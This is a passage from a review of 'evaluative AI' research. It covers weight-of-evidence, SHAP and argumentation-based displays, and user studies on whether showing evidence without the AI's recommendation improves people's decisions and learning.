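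The error arises because "not A" combines two diseases, B and C. Finding 1 is three times as common in B as in C, so a patient who has finding 1 but not A probably has B. Patients with B often have finding 2 as well. Finding 2 is therefore stronger evidence against A once we know about finding 1, and its weight drops from −0.56 to −0.75. Adding that to 1.10 gives the correct 0.35.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues define the total this way, with each feature's weight depending on the features already counted. They allow the simpler sum as an approximation, which they call naive Bayes, when the model doesn't provide the probabilities the full version needs. The simple sum is exact when there are only two options and the findings are independent within each. Le and colleagues used it with three price bands, so their totals would be approximate even if the features of a house were independent. The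 features probably aren't independent. For instance, newer houses may well have better kitchens, in which case the simple sum counts some of the same information twice.

The exact method also has a drawback, which is that the size of each bar depends on which finding you count first. If finding 2 comes first, it keeps its weight of −0.56 and finding 1 drops from 1.10 to 0.90. The total is the same apart from rounding, but a doctor could see a longer or shorter bar for the same finding depending on an arbitrary choice in the software.

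In this example the approximation still puts B first, but with other numbers it doesn't. Suppose finding 1 occurs in 80%, 20% and 10% of patients with A, B and C, and finding 2 in 10%, 50% and 50%. The simple sums are 0.06 for A and −0.30 for B, so a doctor who added up the bars correctly would choose A. By Bayes' rule, though, B is more likely, at 43% against 35%. Le and colleagues treat the largest sum as another way of finding the most probable option when all options start out equally likely. That is true of exact weights but not always of simple sums.

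### Evidence against, compared with what?

A negative weight means that the finding is less probable under this option than under the alternatives, so the weight depends on what the alternatives are. For example, Finding 1 is weak evidence against B when the alternatives are A and C together (−0.15), stronger evidence against B when the only alternative is A (−0.69), and evidence for B when the only alternative is C (+1.10).

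This matters when a program shortens the list. Suppose it drops C as unlikely and recalculates the weights using only A and B. A's total goes from 0.35 to −0.22, so the evidence now opposes A instead of supporting it, although nothing about the patient has changed. Both totals are right because the findings make A more likely than it was at the start, mostly by making C less likely, but support B more strongly. A doctor can't read the bars properly unless the screen shows which diseases the program is comparing.

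Comparing options in pairs can address a question doctors often have, such as why a lesion might be melanoma rather than a carcinoma. The weights for a pair also add up exactly if the findings are independent within each disease. But seven diagnoses make 21 pairs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues handle long lists by ruling out groups of options in steps, for example comparing viral with bacterial diseases, then flu with other viral diseases. However, they designed their method to explain a prediction, and every step keeps the group containing that prediction, so the last step leaves only the predicted answer. An evaluative version would need to let the doctor choose which groups to compare.

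### Putting the evidence on screen

The usual display has a bar for each feature, blue for positive weights and red for negative ones. Even people who build AI models can find this hard to read. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then asked them to explain a model's predictions. Some confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Seven struggled with the idea that options can start out more or less likely, and in the tutorial most of the ten ignored those starting probabilities or used them wrongly. They still correctly answered later questions that depended on the starting probabilities, perhaps because the tool also displayed the final probabilities, which an evaluative screen may not show.

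Showing less evidence would make the screen easier to read, but it can hide a lot. Good suggested treating weights above 2 as notable, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention this as one way to choose what to show. In the worked example, this cutoff would leave the screen blank. It would also hide findings that are weak individually but strong in total. Ten independent findings with a weight of 0.5 each can add up to 5, which is decisive on the verbal scale. Using labels instead of numbers has a similar effect, since the only bar in the worked example rated above "not worth mentioning" is finding 1 against C.

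One of Miller's ideas addresses people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. The doctor picks out the evidence she thinks supports her diagnosis. The program then highlights the findings that count most strongly against that diagnosis, and any other diagnoses that her chosen evidence supports equally well. Nobody seems to have built this yet, but it fits Rudolph's study, in which the best residents tested their first idea against contrary signs.

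### Letting the user discount evidence

Le and colleagues add one more term to the sum:

$$\text{woe}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i \times \text{woe}(h \mid x_i)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ stands for how important the person thinks feature *i* is. The paper's example is a skin image with a lot of hair. A model may have learned to associate hair with some diagnosis, but a doctor knows that hair is irrelevant, so in effect she sets its $\gamma$ to zero in her head. The program's bars stay the same.

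Discounting a finding can change a person's answer. If the doctor in the worked example halves the weight of finding 2 because she doesn't trust the test behind it, A's total becomes 0.82 and B's 0.30. She now favours A, even if the model predicts something else.

The instructions in the house-price experiment told participants to treat construction quality, age and location as more important than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because an owner can't easily change them. This use of importance is more doubtful, since the weight of evidence already measures how informative each feature is about the price. A kitchen may be easy to replace and still be a good indicator of a house's sale price. Discounting a feature makes sense when the user has a reason to think that a pattern in the data won't hold in this case, as with the hair, but otherwise it discards useful information.

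### Does the evidence describe the model or the world?

Weights of evidence can describe either a model or the things it classifies. Le and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to house sales in Ames, Iowa, so a weight in their study estimates how much more or less common a feature was among houses in one price band than among the rest. The estimate describes the houses, but it depends on the classifier's assumptions.

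Many models don't provide these probabilities. For those, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend fitting a second model to the first one's predictions, not to the true answers. The weight then compares cases the AI calls melanoma with cases it calls something else. If the AI calls every hairy lesion melanoma, hair will count as strong evidence for melanoma. This accurately describes the AI and is useful to someone checking the software, but it could badly mislead a doctor who takes it as a fact about skin.

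The researchers also tested how well their method could recover a model's weights from a limited number of examples, and it did better with more examples. Both models in the test assumed independent features, so, as the researchers note, the test doesn't measure the errors that arise when that assumption is wrong.

### Evidence from SHAP values

SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's output, always describes the model. It takes the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. Each feature's share is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

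We can apply this to the worked example. With no findings, the model gives A a probability of 33%. Adding finding 1 first raises this to 60%, a gain of 27 points. Adding it after finding 2 raises the probability from 22% to 41%, a gain of 19. The average is 23 points, which is the SHAP value of finding 1 for A. Finding 2 gets −15, and 33 + 23 − 15 gives the model's actual output of 41%. (Some software handles missing features differently and would get other numbers.)

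"Evidence against" A means that the finding lowers the model's output for A compared with the average case. It doesn't directly measure how often patients with A have the finding. The starting point and the values for an option add up exactly to the model's output for that option, so a doctor who can see them for every option can work out the hidden prediction and its exact probability.

SHAP values for probabilities also depend on how common an option is. A finding that doubles the odds of a disease always has a weight of evidence of 0.69, but it adds 17 percentage points to a probability of 50% and only one point to a probability of 1%. A screen that sorted evidence by SHAP value could make an important clue to a rare disease look trivial.

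*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) used SHAP values in this way. Participants read 20 personal characteristics of each of four people and estimated how likely each person was to earn more than the median income. The values came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and each characteristic went on the "for" or "against" list according to the sign of its value. Participants saw this evidence as a graph and as text. Because there were only two possible answers, evidence against an income above the median was also evidence for an income at or below it. With seven diagnoses, people can't tell much from the list for one about which of the others has become more likely.

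A list of pros and cons can make people feel well informed without helping them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and an AI that explained its predictions with Shapley values, which SHAP computes. The explanations made people more confident in their decisions but not more accurate. These people were reviewing an AI's predictions, so the result may not apply to screens that hide the predictions.

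### Evidence from images

*Visual Evaluative AI* first has to create a list of findings from a photograph, because a photograph doesn't come with one. An image-recognition network turns the picture into a large set of numbers, 2,048 in one of the networks tested. The tool reduces these numbers to a few "concepts", visual patterns that a person might recognise, and computes a weight of evidence from how strongly each concept is present.

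One version finds the patterns by itself and gives them names like "Feature 3". The website outlines the pattern on the patient's image and shows five training images that contain the same pattern, and the user has to work out what they have in common. The other version uses 12 concepts with names that dermatologists would know, such as "blue whitish veil" and "irregular streaks". The researchers trained the diagnostic models on the HAM10000 image collection, which has no labels for these concepts, so they taught the software the concepts from a second collection, using 50 images that contained each concept and 50 that didn't.

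"Evidence against melanoma" then means that the features the software detected are more typical of the other lesions in its training images than of the melanomas. This evidence depends on the software as well as the skin. The training images may be unrepresentative, or the software may detect irregular streaks where there are none. A doctor may spot the second mistake by looking at the picture, which makes this evidence easier to check than a bar with only a number.

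The researchers tested how well the concepts predicted diagnoses using the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 100. With one network, the original model scored 80.3, the version with eight unnamed features 80.6 and the version with named concepts 79.5. With another network, the scores were 77.1, 75.8 and 73.1, in the same order. The test set had only 140 images, and scores varied by several points between runs, so small differences mean little. The results show only that the concepts together lead to good predictions, though *Visual Evaluative AI* takes them as a sign that the evidence is accurate. The software could consistently mislabel a concept and still predict well. The paper reports no test with doctors or other users.

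The training also treated all seven diagnoses as equally common, with 1,000 images of each. In the original collection, only 75 of the 10,015 images show a dermatofibroma. If the evidence for dermatofibroma has a total weight of 3, it multiplies the odds by about 20. That makes the diagnosis 77% likely if the starting probability is one in seven, but only 13% likely if it is 75 in 10,015. Users have to make this correction themselves, and the trouble some practitioners had with starting probabilities suggests that many won't.

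### Evidence as a network of arguments

Weights of evidence link each observation directly to each option. Medical reasoning often has more steps. For example, a fever suggests an infection, and the infection is a reason to prescribe a drug. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, August 2026) proposes representing these steps as a network of arguments. It is a position paper and includes no tests with users.

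Each symptom, diagnosis and treatment in the network is an argument, and links show which arguments support or attack others. Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, which might represent how severe a symptom is or how confident someone is that a claim is true. Each link also has a weight for how much one argument affects the other. A formula then adjusts each argument's strength according to what supports and attacks it, working upwards from the symptoms.

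In their example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and asthma, which in turn support or attack three treatments. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and every link has full weight. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, ends at 0.31. All three finish below 0.5 because the attacks on them outweigh the support.

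"Evidence against" here means an attack link in the network. A doctor or researcher might have drawn it, or a language model that extracted the arguments from text. The network therefore represents its builder's view of the world and is only as accurate as that view. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the arguments, links and weights are already correct, and that getting them reliably is a major unsolved problem. A strength of 0.40 isn't a probability, so we can't check it by counting how many patients out of 100 did well on the treatment.

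This approach is attractive because users can see and dispute each step. A doctor who thinks a cough is weak evidence of asthma can weaken that link and see how the strengths change. With weights of evidence, she can only ignore the bar for cough. Yin and colleagues also list principles that the calculation should satisfy. One is that adding support for an option should never lower its rank. Several existing formulas satisfy this principle, but the researchers don't know whether any of them keeps the ranking stable when the weights change slightly.

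This approach less clearly withholds an answer, because it ranks the options. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a user in a hurry could easily treat the top option as a recommendation, which is the fixation Miller wanted to avoid. A designer could show the network and hide the ranking.

### How accurate evidence can mislead

Evidence can favour the wrong answer even when every probability behind it is right. In the worked example, 52 out of 100 patients with both findings have B, but the evidence favours B for the other 48 as well. The doctor's only protection against this error is to realise how close the call is, and the bars show that only roughly.

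In other cases the evidence describes the model faithfully, but the model is missing something. Le and colleagues found an example when they asked a second group of participants to explain their choices. All the evidence for one house supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium", but the house had sold for a high price. The model used only six features, which didn't include the size of the house. A feature that the model doesn't use can't appear as evidence, and the screen doesn't show users that it is missing.

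Hiding the prediction doesn't help with mistakes like these, because the evidence leads people to the same wrong answer. People need another source of knowledge. Le and colleagues warned participants that the decision aid could be wrong about the evidence and they might sometimes want to rely on their own intuition. Miller suggests that systems could show how uncertain each piece of evidence is, and let people record evidence that the program doesn't have. A screen could also show how often cases with the same pattern turned out differently. For the patient in the worked example, it would show that 41 in 100 such patients have A and 7 have C. This would be a useful warning, but it would also reveal that the model predicts B.

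## Do people decide better when they see only the explanation of a hidden prediction?

People sometimes decide better when they see only the explanation. Removing the AI's recommendation but keeping its explanation is the simplest way to test whether hiding the answer helps. In four studies that did this, people made clearly better decisions in two, slightly better ones in a third, and no better ones in the fourth. In one of the two studies with clear improvement, people also learned something, but the AI in that study never made a mistake.

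### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Bansal and colleagues used this experiment as an example of people with an AI doing worse than the AI alone. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the fake ones by imagining a stay at a Chicago hotel. A simple model that gives each word a weight classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. People working unaided got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing.

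Each group had 80 crowd workers, who judged 20 reviews each after three practice ones and earned a bonus for correct answers. Three groups saw an explanation without the prediction. One saw the model's ten most important words highlighted in a single colour, another saw them in lighter and darker blue according to their weight, and the third saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Lai and Tan did not show whether a highlighted word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", because that might have revealed the prediction.

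Both kinds of highlighting helped slightly, and the similar reviews made no clear difference. Showing the prediction helped much more. People who saw it without an explanation got 61.9% right, and those who also saw the shaded words got 72.5%. People who saw the prediction and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate, but no explanation, got 74.6%.

Highlighting helped only slightly, and Lai and Tan suspect that it might not have helped at all without the practice reviews. One participant noticed that the fake practice review was full of "My's" and "I's", and looked for the same pattern later.

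Agreeing more often with such an accurate AI is enough to raise people's scores, so the larger gains from seeing the prediction don't show that they were reasoning better. Another group saw the prediction with ten *random* words highlighted and followed it 73.4% of the time, significantly more than people who saw no highlighting. With the real highlights, people followed it 78.7% of the time. So a good part of the explanation's effect came from highlighting any words, even random ones.

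### Red words and green words

Two years later, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same reviews and a similar model that was 86% accurate. In its main experiment, 480 people in six groups of 80 took a short tutorial with written tips and ten explained examples, then judged 20 reviews each.

One group had no help after the tutorial and got about 60% right. A second saw the model's ten most important words in blue and did not do significantly better. A third saw the same words in red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one, and got about 70%. The other three groups saw the red and green words and the prediction, and some of these groups also saw the written tips or a statement of the AI's accuracy. None did significantly better than the third group, so hiding the prediction seems to have made little difference to people's accuracy.

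The likely reason is that the colours nearly reveal the prediction. In one sample review, seven words are red and three are green, and the model predicts "fake". Counting colours should often give the model's prediction, but not always, because some words weigh more than others and the model also uses words that aren't highlighted. Since there are only two possible answers, the colours also label the evidence for and against each, which makes the third group's screen close to an evaluative one.

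We can't tell from equal accuracy whether people were using their own judgment. Someone who counts red words is following the AI just as much as someone who reads its prediction, and will repeat its mistakes, which came to about three in every 20 reviews. Some people may have added their own judgment, because 26 of the 320 who saw coloured words scored higher than the AI on the 20 reviews they were given, compared with only 2 of 480 in an earlier experiment without any help during the task. But three-quarters of those 320 people also saw the prediction, and with only 20 reviews each, some will have beaten the AI by luck.

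In a further experiment, 480 people saw highlights without a prediction. Some of the highlights came from BERT, a neural network that reads text. BERT was more accurate (90.9%) than the simple model, but people did worse with its highlights. A designer who plans to hide the prediction may therefore do better with a less accurate model whose explanations people can use.

### An AI that was worse than its users

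Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, wanted to rule out that explanations help only by persuading people to agree with a model more accurate than they are. They took comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and had 54 people rate each one. New participants then guessed what share of those raters had called the comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three-quarters, or more. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that their model got wrong. They aimed for the model to be right on half the comments, but it was right on only 37.5% when measured against the new ratings.

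The 480 participants judged 48 comments each and earned five cents for each correct answer. Unaided people got 54.4% right. Those who saw only the explanation, which was red highlighting over words the model rated as toxic, got 51.4%. Those who saw only the prediction got 52.5%, and those who saw both got 52.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

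Carton and colleagues also measured how often unaided people gave the same answer as the model, the comparison that Le and colleagues' experiment lacked. The rate was 43.2% for unaided people, 43.6% for people who saw only the highlights, and 53.5% for people who saw the prediction. Hiding the prediction kept people from following a bad model, but it didn't make them more accurate. People who saw the prediction followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out.

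The highlights did change which mistakes people made. The share of answers that underestimated a comment's toxicity rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, and the share that overestimated it fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. (The paper calls these false negative and false positive rates, but they appear to be shares of all answers, because they and the accuracy add up to 100%.) The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic language elsewhere, so the absence of highlighting misled them.

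Written explanations have done better in content moderation. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave some of their more than 450 participants a sentence or so about the prejudice that a post implied. On subtly toxic posts, explanations written by experts improved people's judgments by 7.2%, and those written by a language model improved them by 2.4%. This is a weak test of hiding the prediction, though, because a moderator who has read which stereotype a post implies hardly needs to be told that it is toxic.

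### Choosing between meals

The best evidence for showing people only the explanation comes from Gajos and Mamykina. They measured whether people chose better with help and whether they still chose better afterwards without it.

Participants compared pairs of meals for carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. The questions covered eight nutrition facts, such as the one about avocados, and each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first tested what the participant already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested what they had learned. The 24 questions appeared in random order, so people couldn't tell which was which.

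Everyone got three kinds of help, each with different facts. With bare feedback, they answered alone and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". With explained feedback, they also saw the relevant fact after answering. The third kind came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, without feedback, and was the only part that changed between experiments. In the first experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and the relevant fact before they answered. In the second, they answered on their own, then saw both and could change their answers (a form of delayed recommendation). In the third, they saw only the fact.

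To measure learning, the researchers compared the share of correct answers before the help ("pre") with the share afterwards ("post"):

$$c = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}} & \text{if post is higher} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{\text{pre}} & \text{if post is lower} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if they are equal} \end{cases}$$

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. To measure the immediate benefit of the help, the same formula uses the second question instead of the third.

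| What the AI showed | People | Immediate benefit | Learning from the AI | Learning from bare feedback | Learning from explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Fact only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three AI designs helped people while they were using them. The immediate benefit was well above the 0.11 to 0.18 in the two feedback conditions, with effect sizes (*r*) between 0.22 and 0.33, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. But only the explanation-only design led to significantly more learning than bare feedback (*r* = 0.23). People who saw only the explanation learned about as much as people who got explained feedback, even though they were never told whether their answers were right.

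The scores for bare feedback aren't zero, but they may not all reflect learning. Eight facts were split between three conditions, so each person had only two or three questions per stage. With two questions per stage and a constant 70% chance of getting each one right, a person would average 0.08 on this formula without learning anything. The relevant result is therefore the difference between conditions.

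Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with new participants (the paper gives the number as 270 in some places and 300 in others). Every difference that was significant in the original was significant again, with effects of similar size. Most people in the original third experiment were paid crowd workers, whereas most in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers. Everyone in the repeat was a volunteer, so payment probably doesn't explain the learning.

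The researchers never compared the AI designs with each other in the same experiment. Explanation-only beat bare feedback and the other two designs didn't detectably do so, but this doesn't establish that explanation-only beat the other two. Besides the recommendation, the screens differed in their green arrows, which pointed to the fact in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. Gajos and Mamykina think the arrows made little difference, since people learned from explained feedback without any arrows.

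The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In the combined data from the third experiment and its repeat, they scored 0.388 for learning from the AI's explanations, compared with 0.255 for people who enjoy it less. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they learned from feedback.

### An assistant that was never wrong

The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers designed the Meal Assistant to always be correct, although participants were told that it was right "most of the time but not always". Participants had no mistakes to copy, so the study gives no evidence that hiding the recommendation reduces over-reliance. Gajos and Mamykina leave that question to later work.

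An explanation shown without a prediction could still mislead people, either because the fact it gives is false or because the fact is true but points to the wrong meal. For example, a salad with avocado may contain less fat than a plate of fried chicken. A participant who sees only "Avocados are a significant source of fat" might choose the salad as the fattier meal, just as a visible recommendation would have led her to do. If people learn more from explanations when they have to work with them, they may also learn more from false ones.

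Errors may reduce learning as well as misdirect it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI's decisions using explanations that were correct 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the time. Only the group with fully correct explanations did better than chance during training, though the 85% group did slightly better than the other two. Learning to predict an AI is a different task from learning about food, but the result suggests that people could learn much less than Gajos and Mamykina found if the assistant makes ordinary mistakes.

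### Why the results differ

| Study | AI alone | Unaided | Explanation only | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, blue words | 87% | 51% | slightly better | 62%, or 73% with blue words |
| Lai and colleagues, blue words | 86% | about 60% | no clear gain | not tested |
| Lai and colleagues, red and green words | 86% | about 60% | about 70% | no clear further gain |
| Carton and colleagues | 38% | 54% | 51% | 53%, or 52% with highlights |
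| Gajos and Mamykina (immediate benefit) | always right | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.34, in a separate experiment |

How well people decide depends a lot on whether they can tell which answer an explanation supports. The best evidence comes from Lai and colleagues' main experiment, which randomly assigned people to see either blue words or words coloured to show which answer each one supported. The screens were otherwise the same, and people who saw the coloured words were about ten percentage points more accurate.

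People often can't tell which prediction a piece of evidence supports. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested words that a model associates with an unexpected kind of review. Without help, people guessed the direction correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. The researchers chose these words because they were unintuitive, so the figure is a worst case. But an AI is most useful when it has noticed a pattern that people haven't, and people will struggle to interpret such patterns without a label showing the direction.

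Even with a label, people may not understand what a pattern means. Before their experiments, Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students as they tried out the task. All 12 who saw explained examples were confused about why certain words pointed to fake reviews, and seven memorised the words or matched patterns. "Chicago" suggests a fake review, probably because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of specific places in it. A student who had only memorised "Chicago" couldn't apply that idea to hotels in other cities.

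The AI's accuracy also matters, because a person who reads an explanation perfectly and adds nothing to it recovers the hidden prediction. Such a person would have been right on 87% of the hotel reviews but 37.5% of the toxic comments, where people did better by relying on their own judgment. To be more accurate than the AI, people need knowledge it lacks, and crowd workers judging fake reviews mostly know very little about them.

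The remaining difference is how much work people must do to get from the explanation to the answer. In the meal study, they only had to spot the food that the fact named. With ten blue words, they had to guess how each one affected the model's prediction and then combine the guesses. Le and colleagues' explanation-only group had a similar task with house prices. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people use an explanation when it makes the task much easier.

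Showing only the explanation has worked best where the answer was easiest to guess, and in those cases the explanation comes close to being a recommendation. The explanations in the meal task also stated facts about the world, which people could use again on the next meal, whereas the word "Chicago" marked in red is a fact about one collection of reviews. With more than two options, it is also harder to write an explanation that is both short and useful. Gajos and Mamykina point out that their facts worked as contrasts between two meals, and that if there were many possible treatments, a system would have to predict which alternatives a doctor had in mind.

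### Is hiding the answer what makes people learn?

Gajos and Mamykina think people learned from the explanation-only screen because they had to process the fact to answer, whereas they could skip it when they also saw a recommendation. People do skip explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers hid an attention test inside an explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it failed. But they had little reason to read closely, because the question was the easiest in the set and the AI had just agreed with their own correct answer.

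The results for explained feedback don't fit this account well, because they show that seeing the answer doesn't by itself prevent learning. People who got explained feedback learned as much as anyone, although the screen showed them the fact and whether they were right at the same time. In the second experiment, people also answered first and then saw an answer with the same kind of fact, yet they learned no more than from feedback alone. To explain the difference, Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay closer attention to feedback on their own performance than to optional advice, or may trust facts from human experts more than facts from an AI.

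*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a similar result. People who saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation of why it was better than the answer they were likely to have in mind scored 0.47 for learning, compared with 0.32 for people who had no AI. The score was 0.41 when the explanation contrasted the suggestion with a random alternative. So people can learn from a visible recommendation, particularly if the explanation addresses the mistake they were about to make.

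Learning didn't protect people from bad advice, though. When the suggestions were good, accuracy across the groups with an AI was 0.56, compared with 0.31 without one. When the suggestions were poor, it was 0.14, compared with 0.29 without one. People can evidently learn from an AI and over-rely on it in the same session, so the learning that Gajos and Mamykina found isn't indirect evidence of less over-reliance.

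### Whether the learning lasts

Participants in the nutrition study typically finished all 24 questions in about six minutes, so "learning" means remembering a fact for a few minutes and applying it to another meal. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a test of whether people retain what they learn from an explanation-only system.

The question may matter because research suggests that other kinds of AI help can leave people worse at working alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which about half of 585 people had an AI's help solving fraction problems. They did better while they had the help, but after losing it they solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a four-week study in which talking to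 an AI helped people judge claims, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over that period. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

Neither experiment showed people the explanation while hiding the answer. If the nutrition result holds up, an explanation-only version should harm people's unaided performance less, or even improve it. A test would need to bring people back later, as *Althea* (2026) did. That fact-checking study contacted participants again after about ten days and included a group who had checked the claims without AI help.

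## Do people decide better when they see the evidence for and against every option?

The evidence comes mainly from four experiments. In one, people decided better with an evaluative screen than with a recommendation. In two they decided no better, and in the fourth the result varied from case to case. All the participants were members of the public, recruited online. The first two experiments both appeared in 2024, and their results seem to contradict each other, but the designs differ so much that both results could be right.

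### House prices in three bands

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to choose one of three price bands for each of 12 houses, after three practice questions. About a hundred saw the model's recommended band and the evidence about it, another hundred saw that evidence without the recommendation, and the rest, the evaluative group, could look at the evidence on all three bands. Participants earned at least £4, plus a £2 bonus if they got nine or more houses right.

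The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right on six and wrong on six. In each set of six, the model was nearly certain about three houses and unsure about the other three. Participants knew that the model could be wrong, but not how often.

| | Recommendation | Explanation-only | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
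| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than the recommendation group (*r* = 0.20) and the explanation-only group (*r* = 0.25), although both effects were small. The three groups took about the same time, but Le and colleagues had expected the evaluative group to be faster.

We can also estimate from the reliance rates what share of houses people got right. If over-reliance includes every case in which the person and the model were both wrong, as in the paper's formula, the recommendation group got 54% right, the explanation-only group 52% and the evaluative group 61%. If the researchers instead counted only matching wrong answers, as in their written definition, these figures are upper limits. Someone who copied the model every time would have got 50% right.

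On average, people using the evaluative screen got a little under one more house in 12 right than people in the recommendation group. They got about 1.2 more right among the six houses that the model got wrong, and about 0.4 fewer among the six that it got right.

The explanation-only group did as well as the evaluative group on the houses the model got wrong, but much worse on the ones it got right. Hiding the recommendation was enough to stop people following bad predictions. To benefit from good predictions, they also needed to know which band the evidence was about and how the other bands compared. Le and colleagues think this is why explanations alone worked badly here but well in Gajos and Mamykina's study, where a fact about avocados led almost directly to the answer.

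After the task, participants rated how much they trusted the decision aid, how hard the task was, how complex the aid was, whether they would like to use it often and whether they felt in control. The explanation-only group gave worse ratings on every question, and the evaluative AI and recommendation groups didn't differ. Miller had expected people to like evaluative AI less than a recommendation, but there was no sign of that. People using evaluative AI also didn't feel more in control than those given a recommendation, although Miller thinks control is the main thing a recommendation takes away. Each participant saw only one design, so nobody was comparing them.

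### What a score of 0.27 means

Someone who knows nothing about house prices and spreads their points evenly would score about 0.22 on this version of the Brier score. All three groups averaged worse than that, and even in the evaluative group, at least three-quarters of participants scored worse.

This doesn't mean that they knew less than nothing, because this version of the score can rank a knowledgeable person below an ignorant one.

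The score does suggest that people's confidence didn't match how often they were right. If it had, they should have averaged 0.25 or lower, however many houses they got right. But we can't tell from the score whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Someone who is right 61% of the time scores about 0.27 whether they always put 78 points or always put 44 points on their favourite band. Participants had no financial reason to report their confidence accurately, since the bonus depended only on which band got the most points.

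Le and colleagues conclude that the evaluative screen helped people to be confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. That may be true, but the scores would look much the same if the screen only helped people to be right more often. If everyone had always put 75 points on their favourite option, the accuracy figures above would give the three groups scores of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.26, very close to the actual scores.

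### What people wrote about their choices

In a second experiment, the researchers showed 95 new people the same houses and screens and asked them to explain each choice in writing. They ran this separately because having to give reasons makes people think harder, which could have changed the first experiment's results. They then sorted 1,031 usable answers by whether the person had used the model's evidence or relied on the house's features and their own knowledge.

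People in the evaluative group used the evidence more often than the other groups did on all but two of the houses. Those who saw a recommendation tended to check it against the house's features, and overruled it if the two didn't seem to match. One participant rejected a prediction because the house was very old and the prediction didn't seem to reflect that. The explanation-only group often ignored the bars and judged the house by its features, apparently because the bars were too hard to understand.

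The answers also show that people noticed when the model's evidence didn't clearly favour one band. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong. One participant wrote that "both medium or low could be viable", and another chose "medium" because the age of the house counted heavily against "low". A person who saw only the recommended band and its evidence couldn't have compared the two bands in this way.

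Le and colleagues use the term "deceptive evidence" for the opposite problem, in which the evidence is strongest for a wrong answer. Their example is the high-priced house that everyone in the evaluative group called "medium". Being able to compare the price bands didn't help, because the evidence across all of them favored "medium".

The model was wrong on six of the 12 houses, with very high confidence on three and low confidence on the other three. The researchers give one over-reliance figure for all six, but the written answers suggest that the evaluative screen helped mainly on the low-confidence houses, where people could see that a second band was nearly as well supported. If so, a recommendation with a probability, which none of the groups saw, might have helped almost as much, because it would also have shown people when the model's confidence was low.

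The evaluative group's greater use of evidence is also hard to interpret, because they had three times as much evidence to write about and all of it came from the same model that produced the wrong predictions.

### Above or below the median income

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, a November 2024 preprint by Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University, reports a much less favourable result. Kornowicz registered his predictions before collecting the data. He recruited 375 participants in Germany, who read descriptions of four real people and used a slider to estimate how likely each person was to earn more than the median of €1,615 a month after tax. Participants received £3 and a bonus of up to £6 based on their Brier score. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25 and get no bonus.

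There were five groups. The first had no AI. The second saw only a recommendation, such as "The AI recommends a probability of 73%". The third, the evidence-only group, saw lists of evidence for and against a higher income, and the fourth saw both the recommendation and the lists. The fifth, the evaluative group, saw nothing at first but could click buttons to open the same two lists.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per case |
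|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Unaided control | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
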